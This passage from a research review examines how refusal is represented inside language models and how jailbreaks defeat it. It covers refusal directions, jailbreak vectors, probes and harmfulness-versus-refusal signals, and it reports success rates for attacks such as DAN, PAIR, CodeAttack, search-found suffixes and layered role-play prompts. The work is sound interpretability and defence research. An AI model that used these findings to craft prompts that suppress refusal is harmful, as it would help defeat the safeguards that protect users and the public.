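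Several directions met this condition and still controlled refusal, though the later ones found did so progressively less well. Removing them together worked better than removing one. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. This suggests that they are not all versions of the same thing.

These results make it less likely that all attacks work by suppressing the same direction. If suppressing any of several directions can stop refusal, two attacks can both succeed while affecting the model differently. But researchers found these directions by changing activations directly, and an attacker can only write prompts. To test whether a prompt can suppress one of these directions, Wollschläger and colleagues used an automated search to find suffixes that did. The suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction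 itself. However, like most suffix searches, this one also rewarded suffixes that made the model begin its reply agreeably, which may explain some of the successes.

A single target might also exist later in the model's computation, since the directions the researchers found could start separately and feed into one step that determines whether the model refuses. The researchers used the difference in means to generate the example answers for their search, and they trained every new direction on those same examples. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

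### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. A request may be incomplete, need an ability the model lacks, or assume that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each kind, they computed a difference in means from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

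Directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Directions recomputed for the same kind from different requests usually had a similarity above 0.95, so the differences between kinds are far too large to be sampling noise.

The similarities don't show that the kinds of refusal have much in common, either. Ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless requests. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless pool were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would meet at 60 degrees. That is a similarity of 0.5, even if the two kinds shared nothing except being unlike the harmless requests. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the directions have the same effect.

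Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction and counted how many of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests it refused. They chose requests so that the model normally refused half of each group. They also classified the reasons the steered model gave for refusing. In a separate test, they removed a direction and measured how many refusals of harmful requests disappeared. The table gives some of their results for Gemma 2 9B.

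| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused when steered | Harmless requests refused when steered | Most common reason given | Refusals lost when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% | 97% | Lack of ability (100%) | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | Unclear request (76%) | 0% |
| Help with crime | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (88%) | 14.1% |
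| Harmless requests that look harmful | 98% | 100% | Safety or ethics (60%) | 4.0% |
| A mixture of all 11 kinds | not reported | not reported | not reported | 81.1% |

Steering along almost any of the directions made the model refuse nearly all requests, whether harmful or harmless, at about equal rates. Refusal rates this close to 100% would hide most differences between directions, but Joad and colleagues report much the same trade-off when the steering was weaker. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests on the Qwen model, which left both refusal rates near their starting point of about 50%.

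The stated reason did change. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found the same when comparing refusals caused by missing knowledge with refusals for safety. Steering along either direction generally made models refuse more and shifted their explanations towards the matching reason. In the tests by Joad and colleagues, the pattern was less clear on Llama and Qwen, where steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often led to refusals on safety grounds.

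Removing a single direction usually did very little, but removing the mixture did a lot. This may be because each direction combines a part common to all 11 with a part of its own. Suppose the two parts are equally long and the individual parts are unrelated to one another. Then any two directions have a similarity of 0.5, as observed, and each lies 45 degrees from the shared part. Averaging all 11 keeps the shared part at full length but shrinks the rest to 1/√11 of its length, about 30%, so the average lies within 17 degrees of the shared part. Removing the average would then remove most of what the refusals have in common.

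Evidence from sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to all 11 kinds of refusal, and many that appeared in only one or a few. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, among harmful requests alone, the features involved in refusing different instructions overlap by more than 60%.

This fits better with the idea of a common target, since attacks on different kinds of refusal could all work by suppressing the shared part. It also shows how much the choice of requests matters when researchers measure an attack. A direction computed from requests about crime will partly track crime, so an attack that only changes the apparent topic would also lower the projection onto it.

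The results of Joad and colleagues are hard to reconcile with those of Arditi and colleagues. Removing the direction computed from a general set of unsafe requests undid only 14% of Llama-3 8B's refusals, whereas Arditi and colleagues had undone nearly all of them. The 14% also doesn't fit well with Joad and colleagues' own statement that removing this direction made safety refusals collapse while 30% to 50% of the non-safety refusals remained. The two teams used different requests to compute and test their directions, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

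Mistaken refusals, or over-refusals, may be harder to capture with a single direction than refusals of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that it takes substantially more dimensions to account for 80% of the variation in activations during over-refusals than during refusals of harmful requests. A developer who weakens a single direction to reduce over-refusal might therefore lose justified refusals before fixing the mistaken ones.

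### When one direction is enough

The cones and the single direction are compatible if many directions exist and any one of them can control a model's refusals. To test this, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions are needed to both cause and suppress refusal reliably, increasing the number from one to five to find where adding more stopped helping. For safety refusals in two small models, one direction was enough. Three methods of computing it gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, except that one method was less effective on the Llama model.

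But removing the safety direction had little effect when the instructions told a model to refuse every request. Even five directions computed specifically for this kind of refusal could not control it reliably. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of refusal have different structures inside the model. They computed the safety directions from requests and the blanket-refusal directions from written answers, so the method may explain part of the difference. The result partly fits the earlier finding that Llama-2 kept refusing under its default system prompt, though in the newer models an instruction to refuse only harmful requests gave little protection once the safety direction was removed.

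A single direction may not account for safety refusals in every model. Winninger found that removing one direction stopped most refusals in the smallest Qwen 3 model but few in the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Size alone can't be the reason, since the method worked for Arditi and colleagues on a 72-billion-parameter model. The Qwen 3 models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which may give them more opportunities to refuse. In Winninger's tests, removing one direction did stop refusals in a Qwen 2.5 model of about the same size that doesn't reason first. All of these are open models, and the largest current models may differ.

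Refusal may be so concentrated in some models because of the examples they learned from. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that refusals which all begin the same way push a model's activations in nearly the same direction during training. A simple measure of variety in the openings is

1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

If every refusal begins with "I", the value is 1. If the refusals divide evenly among 16 different first tokens, it is 16.

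Labunets tested this idea by training copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different first tokens. Labunets then compared the first version of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions. In copies trained with more varied first tokens, the changes in activations spread over more dimensions, and removing one direction undid fewer refusals.

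This ties the refusal direction to shallow alignment, since training on a few stock openings may also concentrate refusal in a single direction. Training that rewards more varied responses, such as the safe completions OpenAI used for GPT-5, might spread it across more directions. But Labunets tested only the removal of a single direction from one small model, so it is still unknown whether varied openings would also help against jailbreak prompts.

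## Do different attacks work in the same way inside the model?

Researchers can stop a model from refusing by removing directions from its activations, but jailbreak prompts may not all change the activations that way. Two teams compared what many types of attack do inside the same models and reached opposite conclusions. One found that a correction computed from one type of attack also stops most other types, which suggests a common mechanism. The other found evidence of many mechanisms, because the signs of a successful attack differ between methods.

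### The shift that an attack produces

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. Most of the types came from Wei and colleagues. They added translation into Italian, requests split into pieces, and two kinds of suffix found by search. They tested them all on four chat models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

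For each request, they recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of the instruction, once with the jailbreak and once without. The difference is the shift that the jailbreak produces. Averaging the shifts for one type of jailbreak *j* over *n* requests gives what they call a jailbreak vector:

*v*ⱼ = (1/*n*) Σ [*h*(request with jailbreak *j*) − *h*(plain request)]

Both prompts make the same request, so its topic largely cancels out and the vector mostly reflects what the jailbreak adds.

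Before averaging the shifts, Ball and colleagues checked whether they form groups. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few axes along which a set of points varies most, so that people can plot lists of thousands of numbers in two dimensions. Shifts from the same type of jailbreak clustered together, even when a search program had produced a different gibberish suffix for each request. In the two Vicuna models, related types also lay close together. For example, rules about writing style formed one group, and requests hidden among creative writing tasks formed another. The pattern was weaker in Qwen and MPT.

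These clusters are weak evidence about why the attacks work. A model has to represent a prompt's content, so prompts with similar wording should produce similar activations whether or not they succeed for the same reason. Ball and colleagues add that prompts with very different wording could trigger the same process.

They therefore compared the vectors themselves and found that every pair had a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. But as with the directions for different kinds of refusal, similarities of this size can arise merely because all the vectors start from the same plain requests.

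Whatever the shifts have in common might also be unrelated to refusal. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, could distinguish jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones by the activations the prompts produced in a range of models. Some of these were base models, so jailbreak prompts produce a recognisable pattern even in models with hardly any refusal to suppress.

### Subtracting one attack's shift from another

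Steering is a better test because it shows what the vectors do. For each model, Ball and colleagues chose the 12 to 14 types of jailbreak that worked best. After reading the answers, they dropped one type for Qwen because the model had often just repeated the question, which the automated judge had counted as a success. For each remaining type, they took 20 successful jailbreaks that they had not used to compute its vector. They then subtracted one type's vector from the activations at every token while the model processed the prompt and wrote its answer. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

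The table shows how many of these jailbreaks still succeeded. Each figure is an average over all the types tested on that model, including the type the vector came from.

| Source of the subtracted vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about writing style | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Eager opening | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Suffixes tailored to each request | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
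| Villainous persona | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 1.9% | 13.9% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Every jailbreak vector cut the success rate from 100% to between 0% and 14%, while the random control vector cut it to between 57% and 71%. The jailbreaks were fragile, since the random vector alone stopped roughly a third of them. When the random vector blocked a role-play prompt on Qwen, the model broke off its answers, whereas jailbreak vectors usually produced a clear refusal, sometimes with repetitions.

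Ball and colleagues also added the vectors while the models answered plain harmful requests. The models then gave harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, depending on the vector and the model, compared with at most 19% of the time with a random vector. The vectors therefore contain something that causes compliance.

Wei and colleagues had proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Vectors from attacks attributed to either cause also blocked attacks attributed to the other. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues suggest that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism". *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that handles images and text, where a direction computed from one category of harm also blocked attacks in four others. However,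 that experiment varied the subject of the request, not the attack technique.

### Predicting which attacks will succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five newer models. The 10,800 attempts they report include the 300 plain requests. Some of the 35 methods, such as the neutral greeting that Wei and colleagues had compared with the eager opening, are controls rather than attacks.

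The team trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether the model would go on to give a harmful answer. Each probe received the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. The simplest kind computes

*p*(success) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This linear probe looks along a single direction *w*, and predicts success if the activations lie far enough along it. The other two kinds were small neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns. Half of the training examples were successful attacks, so guessing would be right half the time.

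The probes were right 70% to 89% of the time on new prompts from attack methods they had been trained on. For a harder test, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested the probes on the tenth, repeating this until each attack had been left out once. The ranges in the table cover the three kinds of probe.

| Model | Median success rate of the methods | Probe accuracy on familiar attacks | Average accuracy in the held-out test |
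|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Accuracy on individual held-out attacks often fell below 50%. The averages may be slightly too high, because they seem to include one result for familiar attacks. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit features of the prompt that don't overlap.

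They also used the probes to steer the models. Changing the activations until one of the neural-network probes predicted success raised average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%. The opposite change lowered it to 5%. Steering with the linear probe had a weaker effect, raising compliance to 28% or lowering it to 15%. The team kept only changes that left the models' scores on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged.

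So the probes had found something that influences what the model does. But these experiments don't show that attacks work differently from one another, because the team trained the probes on all the methods together and tested them on requests with no attack. If anything, the results slightly favour a common mechanism, since one probe trained on a mixture of attacks could control the response to plain requests. The advantage of the more complicated probes is also uncertain. Among probes that read only one layer, the linear one raised compliance more (to 33%, against 22%), although in that comparison the team didn't require the model to maintain its knowledge scores.

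### Why a probe can fail on a new attack

Different mechanisms would explain the poor results on held-out attacks, but so would several problems with the probes.

A probe can do well on familiar attacks by recognising the method. On Ministral, one role-play prompt succeeded more than 90% of the time, while Base64 requests were among the least successful. A probe that learned only to tell these methods apart would predict both outcomes well but have no basis for predicting whether a new method would work. Its failure on new methods would not rule out a common cause, because the probe could do well on familiar attacks without detecting one.

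Another problem is the cut-off. A probe predicts success when its score exceeds 0.5, but unfamiliar text can push all its scores up or down together. The probe may then misclassify most prompts even though it ranks them correctly. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes this problem in probes that detect malicious intent. On one unfamiliar dataset, all five kinds of probe were right less than 3% of the time. But on unfamiliar datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the best kind ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one about 92% of the time. A probe with below-chance accuracy can therefore still contain a useful signal. Measuring how well Kirch and colleagues' probes rank the prompts within each held-out attack would show whether they had this problem.

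The attacks' success rates could also be part of the reason the probes seemed to transfer so much better on Ministral than on Llama 3.2 3B. The held-out tests list 300 prompts for each attack, apparently one for every request. On Llama, no method succeeded more than 14% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The trained probes averaged 55% to 64% accuracy, so they must have predicted success far too often. Predicting success too often would lower accuracy much less on Ministral, where many attacks succeed.

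Successes on the most robust models may also have little to do with the attacks. When Kirch and colleagues ranked the methods by their success on Llama 3.2 3B, the neutral greeting came first and the plain requests came fourth, so most of the attacks made this model less likely to answer. A probe for "jailbreak success" on such a model may mainly detect which requests the model would answer anyway.

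These problems weaken the case for many separate mechanisms, but they don't establish a common one. If success always depended on one simple quantity that a linear probe could read, probes trained on nine attacks should have had a good chance of detecting it in the tenth. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

### How both results can be right

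Ball and colleagues asked what restores refusal after an attack has succeeded, while Kirch and colleagues asked what distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones.

The same mechanism can be present in both successful and failed attacks. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports that, within a single attack family, suffixes that worked on more requests had a stronger influence on the model's attention in its later-middle layers. This relationship also held among only the attempts that the model refused. So a suffix can act on the model in the usual way and still not be enough for a particular request. A probe that compares successes with failures could miss such a mechanism, while a jailbreak vector would include it, because the vector is computed by comparing prompts with and without the attack.

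The models also differed greatly in how easily they were jailbroken. On the Vicuna models and Qwen1.5, the role-play prompt AIM succeeded more than 90% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best method Kirch and colleagues tried succeeded 40% of the time. The studies used different judges, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. A weakly trained model may have a single fragile safeguard that every attack disables in the same way, while the attacks that still succeed on a more robust model may work in different ways. Ministral fits this idea, since it was the least robust of the newer models and the probes transferred best on it, though its higher attack success rates could also explain the better transfer.

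Neither study tested transfer to encoded requests, the clearest cases of mismatched generalization. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and ROT13. Kirch and colleagues included both in their collection, but their held-out test covered only the ten most successful attacks, and encoded requests were among the least successful on every model. This gap matters because skilled attackers often use encodings. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues assembled, mostly from experienced testers attacking real safeguards, 19 used ciphers. An encoded request might get an answer because the model never begins to refuse, in which case there is no refusal for the attack to suppress.

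### A shared cause or a shared remedy

Subtracting a jailbreak vector may simply push the model towards refusing. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so a large enough push could stop any attack, however it works. Stopping two attacks with the same vector therefore doesn't show that they work in the same way. Ball and colleagues' steering tests can't rule this out, because every test prompt contained a harmful request, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would have got a perfect score.

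An invented example shows how attacks with different causes could produce the same results. Suppose a model has three activations per token, and the first measures how far its tendency to refuse has fallen below the level for a plain harmful request. Three attacks produce these shifts:

| Attack | Shift | After subtracting the role-play shift |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Suffix | (1, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
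| Competing instructions | (0, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |

Every pair of shifts has a cosine similarity of 0.5, as in the real data. Role-play and the suffix both lower the tendency to refuse, and subtracting the role-play shift returns it to normal. The third attack leaves that tendency unchanged and works by giving the model a stronger reason to comply. Subtracting the role-play shift therefore makes the model more inclined to refuse than it was for the plain request, which may be enough to stop this attack too. A researcher would see similar shifts and successful blocking for all three attacks, although only two share a cause.

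The subtraction also leaves the suffix prompt at the same distance from the plain request, √2. It restores the refusal without undoing the suffix's other effects. Real suffixes do seem to have large effects beyond refusal. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measures how unusual a prompt's activations are and reports a median of 7.1 for prompts with suffixes found by search, compared with 2.7 for both ordinary harmful and ordinary harmless prompts.

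To separate the two readings, researchers could restore the refusal signal to its normal level and no further. If *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, they would change the activations during an attack to

*h*′ = *h* + (*p*_plain − *p*_attack) *r*

where each *p* is the projection onto *r*, measured for the same request without and with the attack. In the invented example, this would stop role-play and the suffix but leave the third attack untouched. If it stopped every family of real attacks, a weakened refusal signal would be a shared cause. If some families kept working until researchers pushed the signal above its normal level, refusal would be only a shared remedy for those families.

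A second step would be to take the refusal part out of each jailbreak vector and subtract what remains:

*u*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ − (*v*ⱼ · *r*) *r*

If the remainder from one family still stopped attacks from other families, the families would share something besides their effect on this direction. The test should include encoded requests and recent models, and measure whether the model still answers harmless requests. It would also have to account for models with several refusal directions, because restoring the wrong one could make a shared cause look like separate causes.

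### What the 2026 studies add

Several studies from 2026 cover parts of this experiment, but none uses it to settle the dispute. In the closest, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) computed average shifts from five types of jailbreak that wrap a request in a template. They then tested the result on held-out attacks, including a different kind of template, requests split into pieces, five kinds of persuasion, and PAIR, which uses one language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until another model answers it. Kirch and colleagues had also used two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

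Their method is more selective than subtracting a whole vector. It compares the activations for the words of the request with and without the template, and uses a sparse autoencoder to express the difference as a list of features. A statistical test identifies which features change consistently, and the method shifts only those back towards their values for the plain request. This protected all four models against the held-out attacks, so the transfer that Ball and colleagues found is not limited to old and weakly defended models.

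Assogba and colleagues also measured the side effects of the protection. When they applied an ordinary average shift to Llama 3.1 8B, much like the one Ball and colleagues had used, the model lost much of its usefulness in the tests on held-out attacks. The selective version did far better, but it often needed tens or hundreds of features, which is hard to reconcile with a single simple mechanism. Its main drawback was that models became worse at following instructions, and this problem grew as safety improved. Competing objectives would predict this trade-off if attacks exploit the model's training to follow instructions. But making a model less obedient could also weaken an attack that worked for some other reason. The experiment doesn't separate the refusal part of the shift from the rest, so it too leaves open whether the attacks share a cause or only a remedy.

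Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the parts of a model that attacks weaken. They pooled successful attacks of several kinds, including suffixes, automatic rewriting and prompts filled with examples of compliance. In each of two Llama models, about 20 attention heads that normally contribute to refusal became much less active under attack. Most of these heads were in the first few layers. The words of the attack, not those of the request, caused the drop in activity.

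Yin and colleagues then weakened some of these heads while the models read plain harmful requests. With eight heads weakened, Llama-3 8B gave harmful answers 95% of the time and Llama-2 7B 82%. Weakening about 20 random heads produced harmful answers only 4% and 10% of the time. Weakening these particular heads is therefore enough to cause a jailbreak. Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also work in other ways. Because they pooled the attacks, their results also don't show whether every family weakens the same heads. To test for a shared cause, researchers would have to restore the heads during attacks from one family at a time and see which attacks stop working.

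Switching off the features that an attack activates most strongly may not stop it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested this on four successful attacks, switching off the three features that each had activated most strongly. The model still gave harmful answers in all four cases. These features may not be the ones that make the attacks work, or other features may have compensated for their loss.

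*HARC* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that attacks work differently inside the model. It measured a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction during three attacks. A DAN prompt suppressed the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction stayed active. PAIR did the reverse, and an attack that disguises the request as computer code suppressed both. If these measurements are right, restoring the refusal direction to its normal level of activity should work against the DAN prompt but do little against PAIR, which didn't suppress it. The measurements don't show which of these changes made each attack succeed, and three attacks are too few to establish how common each pattern is.

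## Models that recognise harm but do not refuse

A jailbreak may succeed because it hides the harm in a request from the model, or because the model detects the harm and answers anyway. In the second case, developers would need to strengthen the link between detecting harm and refusing, rather than improve detection. Ball and colleagues found signs that jailbreaks hide harm, since effective ones noticeably lowered the harmfulness signal in the models they studied. But later studies that measure harmfulness and refusal separately found attacks that mainly weaken the link between the two.

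### Telling harmfulness from refusal

Arditi and colleagues couldn't tell whether their direction represented harm or refusal, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. None of these requests used a jailbreak.

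They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these markers were missing, which suggests that refusal partly forms at the markers.

At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay close to other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model answered, and those same requests lay close to harmless ones that it answered. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

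The grouping could still be misleading. If a model answers a harmful request because it mistakes the request for a harmless one, activations that track perceived harm would also group with those from harmless requests. Ordinary steering doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

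| Request | Answer without steering | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The results for the harmfulness direction are convincing. Adding it makes the model refuse in ordinary use but answer "Certainly" in this test, so it can't just be making negative words or agreement more likely. A change in the model's representation of how harmful the request is would explain both effects.

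The refusal direction is harder to interpret. Adding it made the model answer that a request about making a bomb could not cause harm, so the direction seems to promote "No" whatever the question. But the test can't rule out an effect on the model's judgement, because if the steering had made the cake seem dangerous, the push towards "No" could have hidden it. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting the words that models use to refuse. If so, when Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B and it refused to discuss yoga, its claim that yoga could be dangerous may just have been how it continued a refusal it had already begun.

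### Jailbreaks that leave the harmfulness signal in place

Zhao and colleagues measured both signals for jailbreaks that used persuasion, prompt templates or suffixes found by search. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some prompts.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector that flags a request if the activations it produces in the model are closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. Their clearest figures are for persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2. They report that the detector flagged 75% of these, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. Qwen2 thus seems to have represented about three quarters of the prompts as harmful, even though it answered them. However, the detector could also score well by reacting to the persuasive language itself. Ruling this out would require testing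 it on harmless requests written in the same style.

The harmfulness signal also survived training that taught models to accept harmful requests, so developers or attackers can apparently change whether a model refuses without much changing what it detects as harmful. But *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A low reading could therefore mean that the researchers computed the direction from a different kind of harm from the one in the request.

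### Three attacks with three different patterns

*HARC* uses the same two token positions to compare three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B: a DAN prompt, PAIR and CodeAttack, which disguises a request as computer code. The researchers also computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers, to test whether the model registers harm in what it is writing.

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
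|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | Both high |
| DAN | High | Low | Both high |
| PAIR | Below zero | High | Both high |
| CodeAttack | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Both weaker, but distinct from harmless answers |

DAN seems to stop the model from refusing even though it recognises the harm, while CodeAttack seems to hide the harm from the model. These measurements come from a late layer, where the directions for harm and refusal are clearly different. Around the 12th of the model's 32 layers, the two directions are very similar, so a researcher who measured only there could easily mistake one signal for the other.

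PAIR is puzzling because the model answered despite a high refusal signal. *HARC* concludes that suppressing either signal is enough for a jailbreak, but this doesn't explain why the refusal signal failed to stop the answer. The direction at this late layer may track refusal without controlling it. The researchers displayed this layer because the directions are most distinct there, whereas Arditi and colleagues picked the direction that best controlled refusal. The harmfulness reading may also be low partly because the researchers took it at the last token. PAIR rewrites the whole prompt, so that token may be far from the harmful part.

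The three patterns were also less distinct on Qwen 2.5 7B. DAN and PAIR each left moderate to high levels of both signals, and only CodeAttack produced much the same pattern as on Llama.

While the model was answering, the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks produced both signals about as strongly as plain harmful requests did. *HARC* interprets this as the model recognising the harm too late, when it is already committed to answering. Shallow alignment would explain why the model doesn't stop.

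The return of the harmfulness signal is not very surprising, because the researchers computed the direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so almost any harmful text should score high on it. They also plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signal look as strong as possible. The results show that the model's activations contain a signal of harm that it could use while writing. They don't show that an earlier signal would have changed the outcome, and with DAN the signal was already present before the model began writing.

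### A controlled study of role-play

Persona attacks are the best candidates for breaking the proposed link between detecting harm and refusing, but a DAN prompt differs from a plain request in many ways. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (August 2026) report an experiment that controls for most of these differences. They call the link the "safety relay".

Researchers took 920 harmful requests from two standard test sets and wrote a harmless version of each, with the same topic, grammar and output format. They then placed both versions in the same four role-play settings: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. Because the role-play is identical for both versions, it can't explain any difference in the model's activations.

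Averaged over the settings, role-play cut refusal rates for harmful requests on all four models, from 41–99% to 0–10% depending on the model and test set. A difference in system prompts may explain part of the drop on the Llama and Qwen models, because the plain requests came with a one-line system prompt that the role-play versions lacked. Gemma's refusals also fell steeply, though it had no system prompt in either case.

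Next, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how well each model distinguished the twins. For a given set of tokens, they computed the difference in means between the harmful requests and their harmless twins. Call this difference *r* for plain requests and *d* for the same requests inside role-play. Their score is

score = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without role-play, and a score of 0 means that none of it remains along that direction. The score is called harmfulness retention when computed over the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when computed over the markers that open the assistant's turn.

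Suppose a model has only two activations per token. At the request, let *r* = (4, 2) and *d* = (3, 2). Harmfulness retention is (3 × 4 + 2 × 2) / (4² + 2²) = 16/20 = 0.8, so the role-play preserves most of the difference. At the start of the answer, let *r* = (3, 4) and *d* = (1, 0). Refusal transfer is (1 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 3/25 = 0.12, so the role-play removes nearly all of the difference there.

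The real scores were close to these. The table gives averages over the last quarter of each model's layers for one of the test sets, using only requests that the model refused in their plain form.

| Model | Harmfulness retention when role-play removed the refusal | Refusal transfer when role-play removed the refusal | Refusal transfer when the model still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
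| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | No such cases |

For the three other models, harmfulness retention was about as high for requests they still refused (0.74 to 0.83) as for those they answered, so it doesn't explain which requests got an answer. Refusal transfer explains this better, since it was at least twice as high when the model kept refusing. Some groups of refused requests were tiny; in the academic setting, for instance, Llama still refused only 4 of 457 requests. But the gap in refusal transfer remained when Chowdhury and colleagues left out settings with fewer than 20 refusals.

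On this test set, just before the models answered, the average difference between their activations on harmful requests and on the harmless twins shrank to between 17% and 29% of its normal length. A probe might still recover the information, because a shorter average difference doesn't necessarily erase it.

Harmfulness retention is high partly because these models process text from left to right, so words after the request can't change the request's activations. The instructions at the end of the role-play could not have lowered this score, even if they obscured the harm in the rest of the model's computation. The persona and most of the scenario come before the request and could have lowered it, so the high score is evidence about their effect.

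### Which parts of the role-play matter

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and a suffix. The suffix here is ordinary text that gives a task, rules and output instructions, not a string found by search. They tested all eight combinations of these parts, including the plain request with none of them. The table shows average results for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 models over both test sets. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

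| Parts included | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

On their own, the three parts raised the rate of harmful answers by about 4, 5 and 13 percentage points. If these effects added up, the full prompt would have succeeded about 36% of the time instead of 80%. This is much better evidence that combinations matter than the experiment by Shida and colleagues, which didn't test every part separately.

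This conclusion is limited because the language model that judged the answers marked about 16% of those in the four-model data as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that even if these labels were wrong in the least favourable way, adding a scenario to the suffix, or a suffix to the scenario, would still increase harmful answers. But in that case it would no longer be clear that the two parts reinforce each other.

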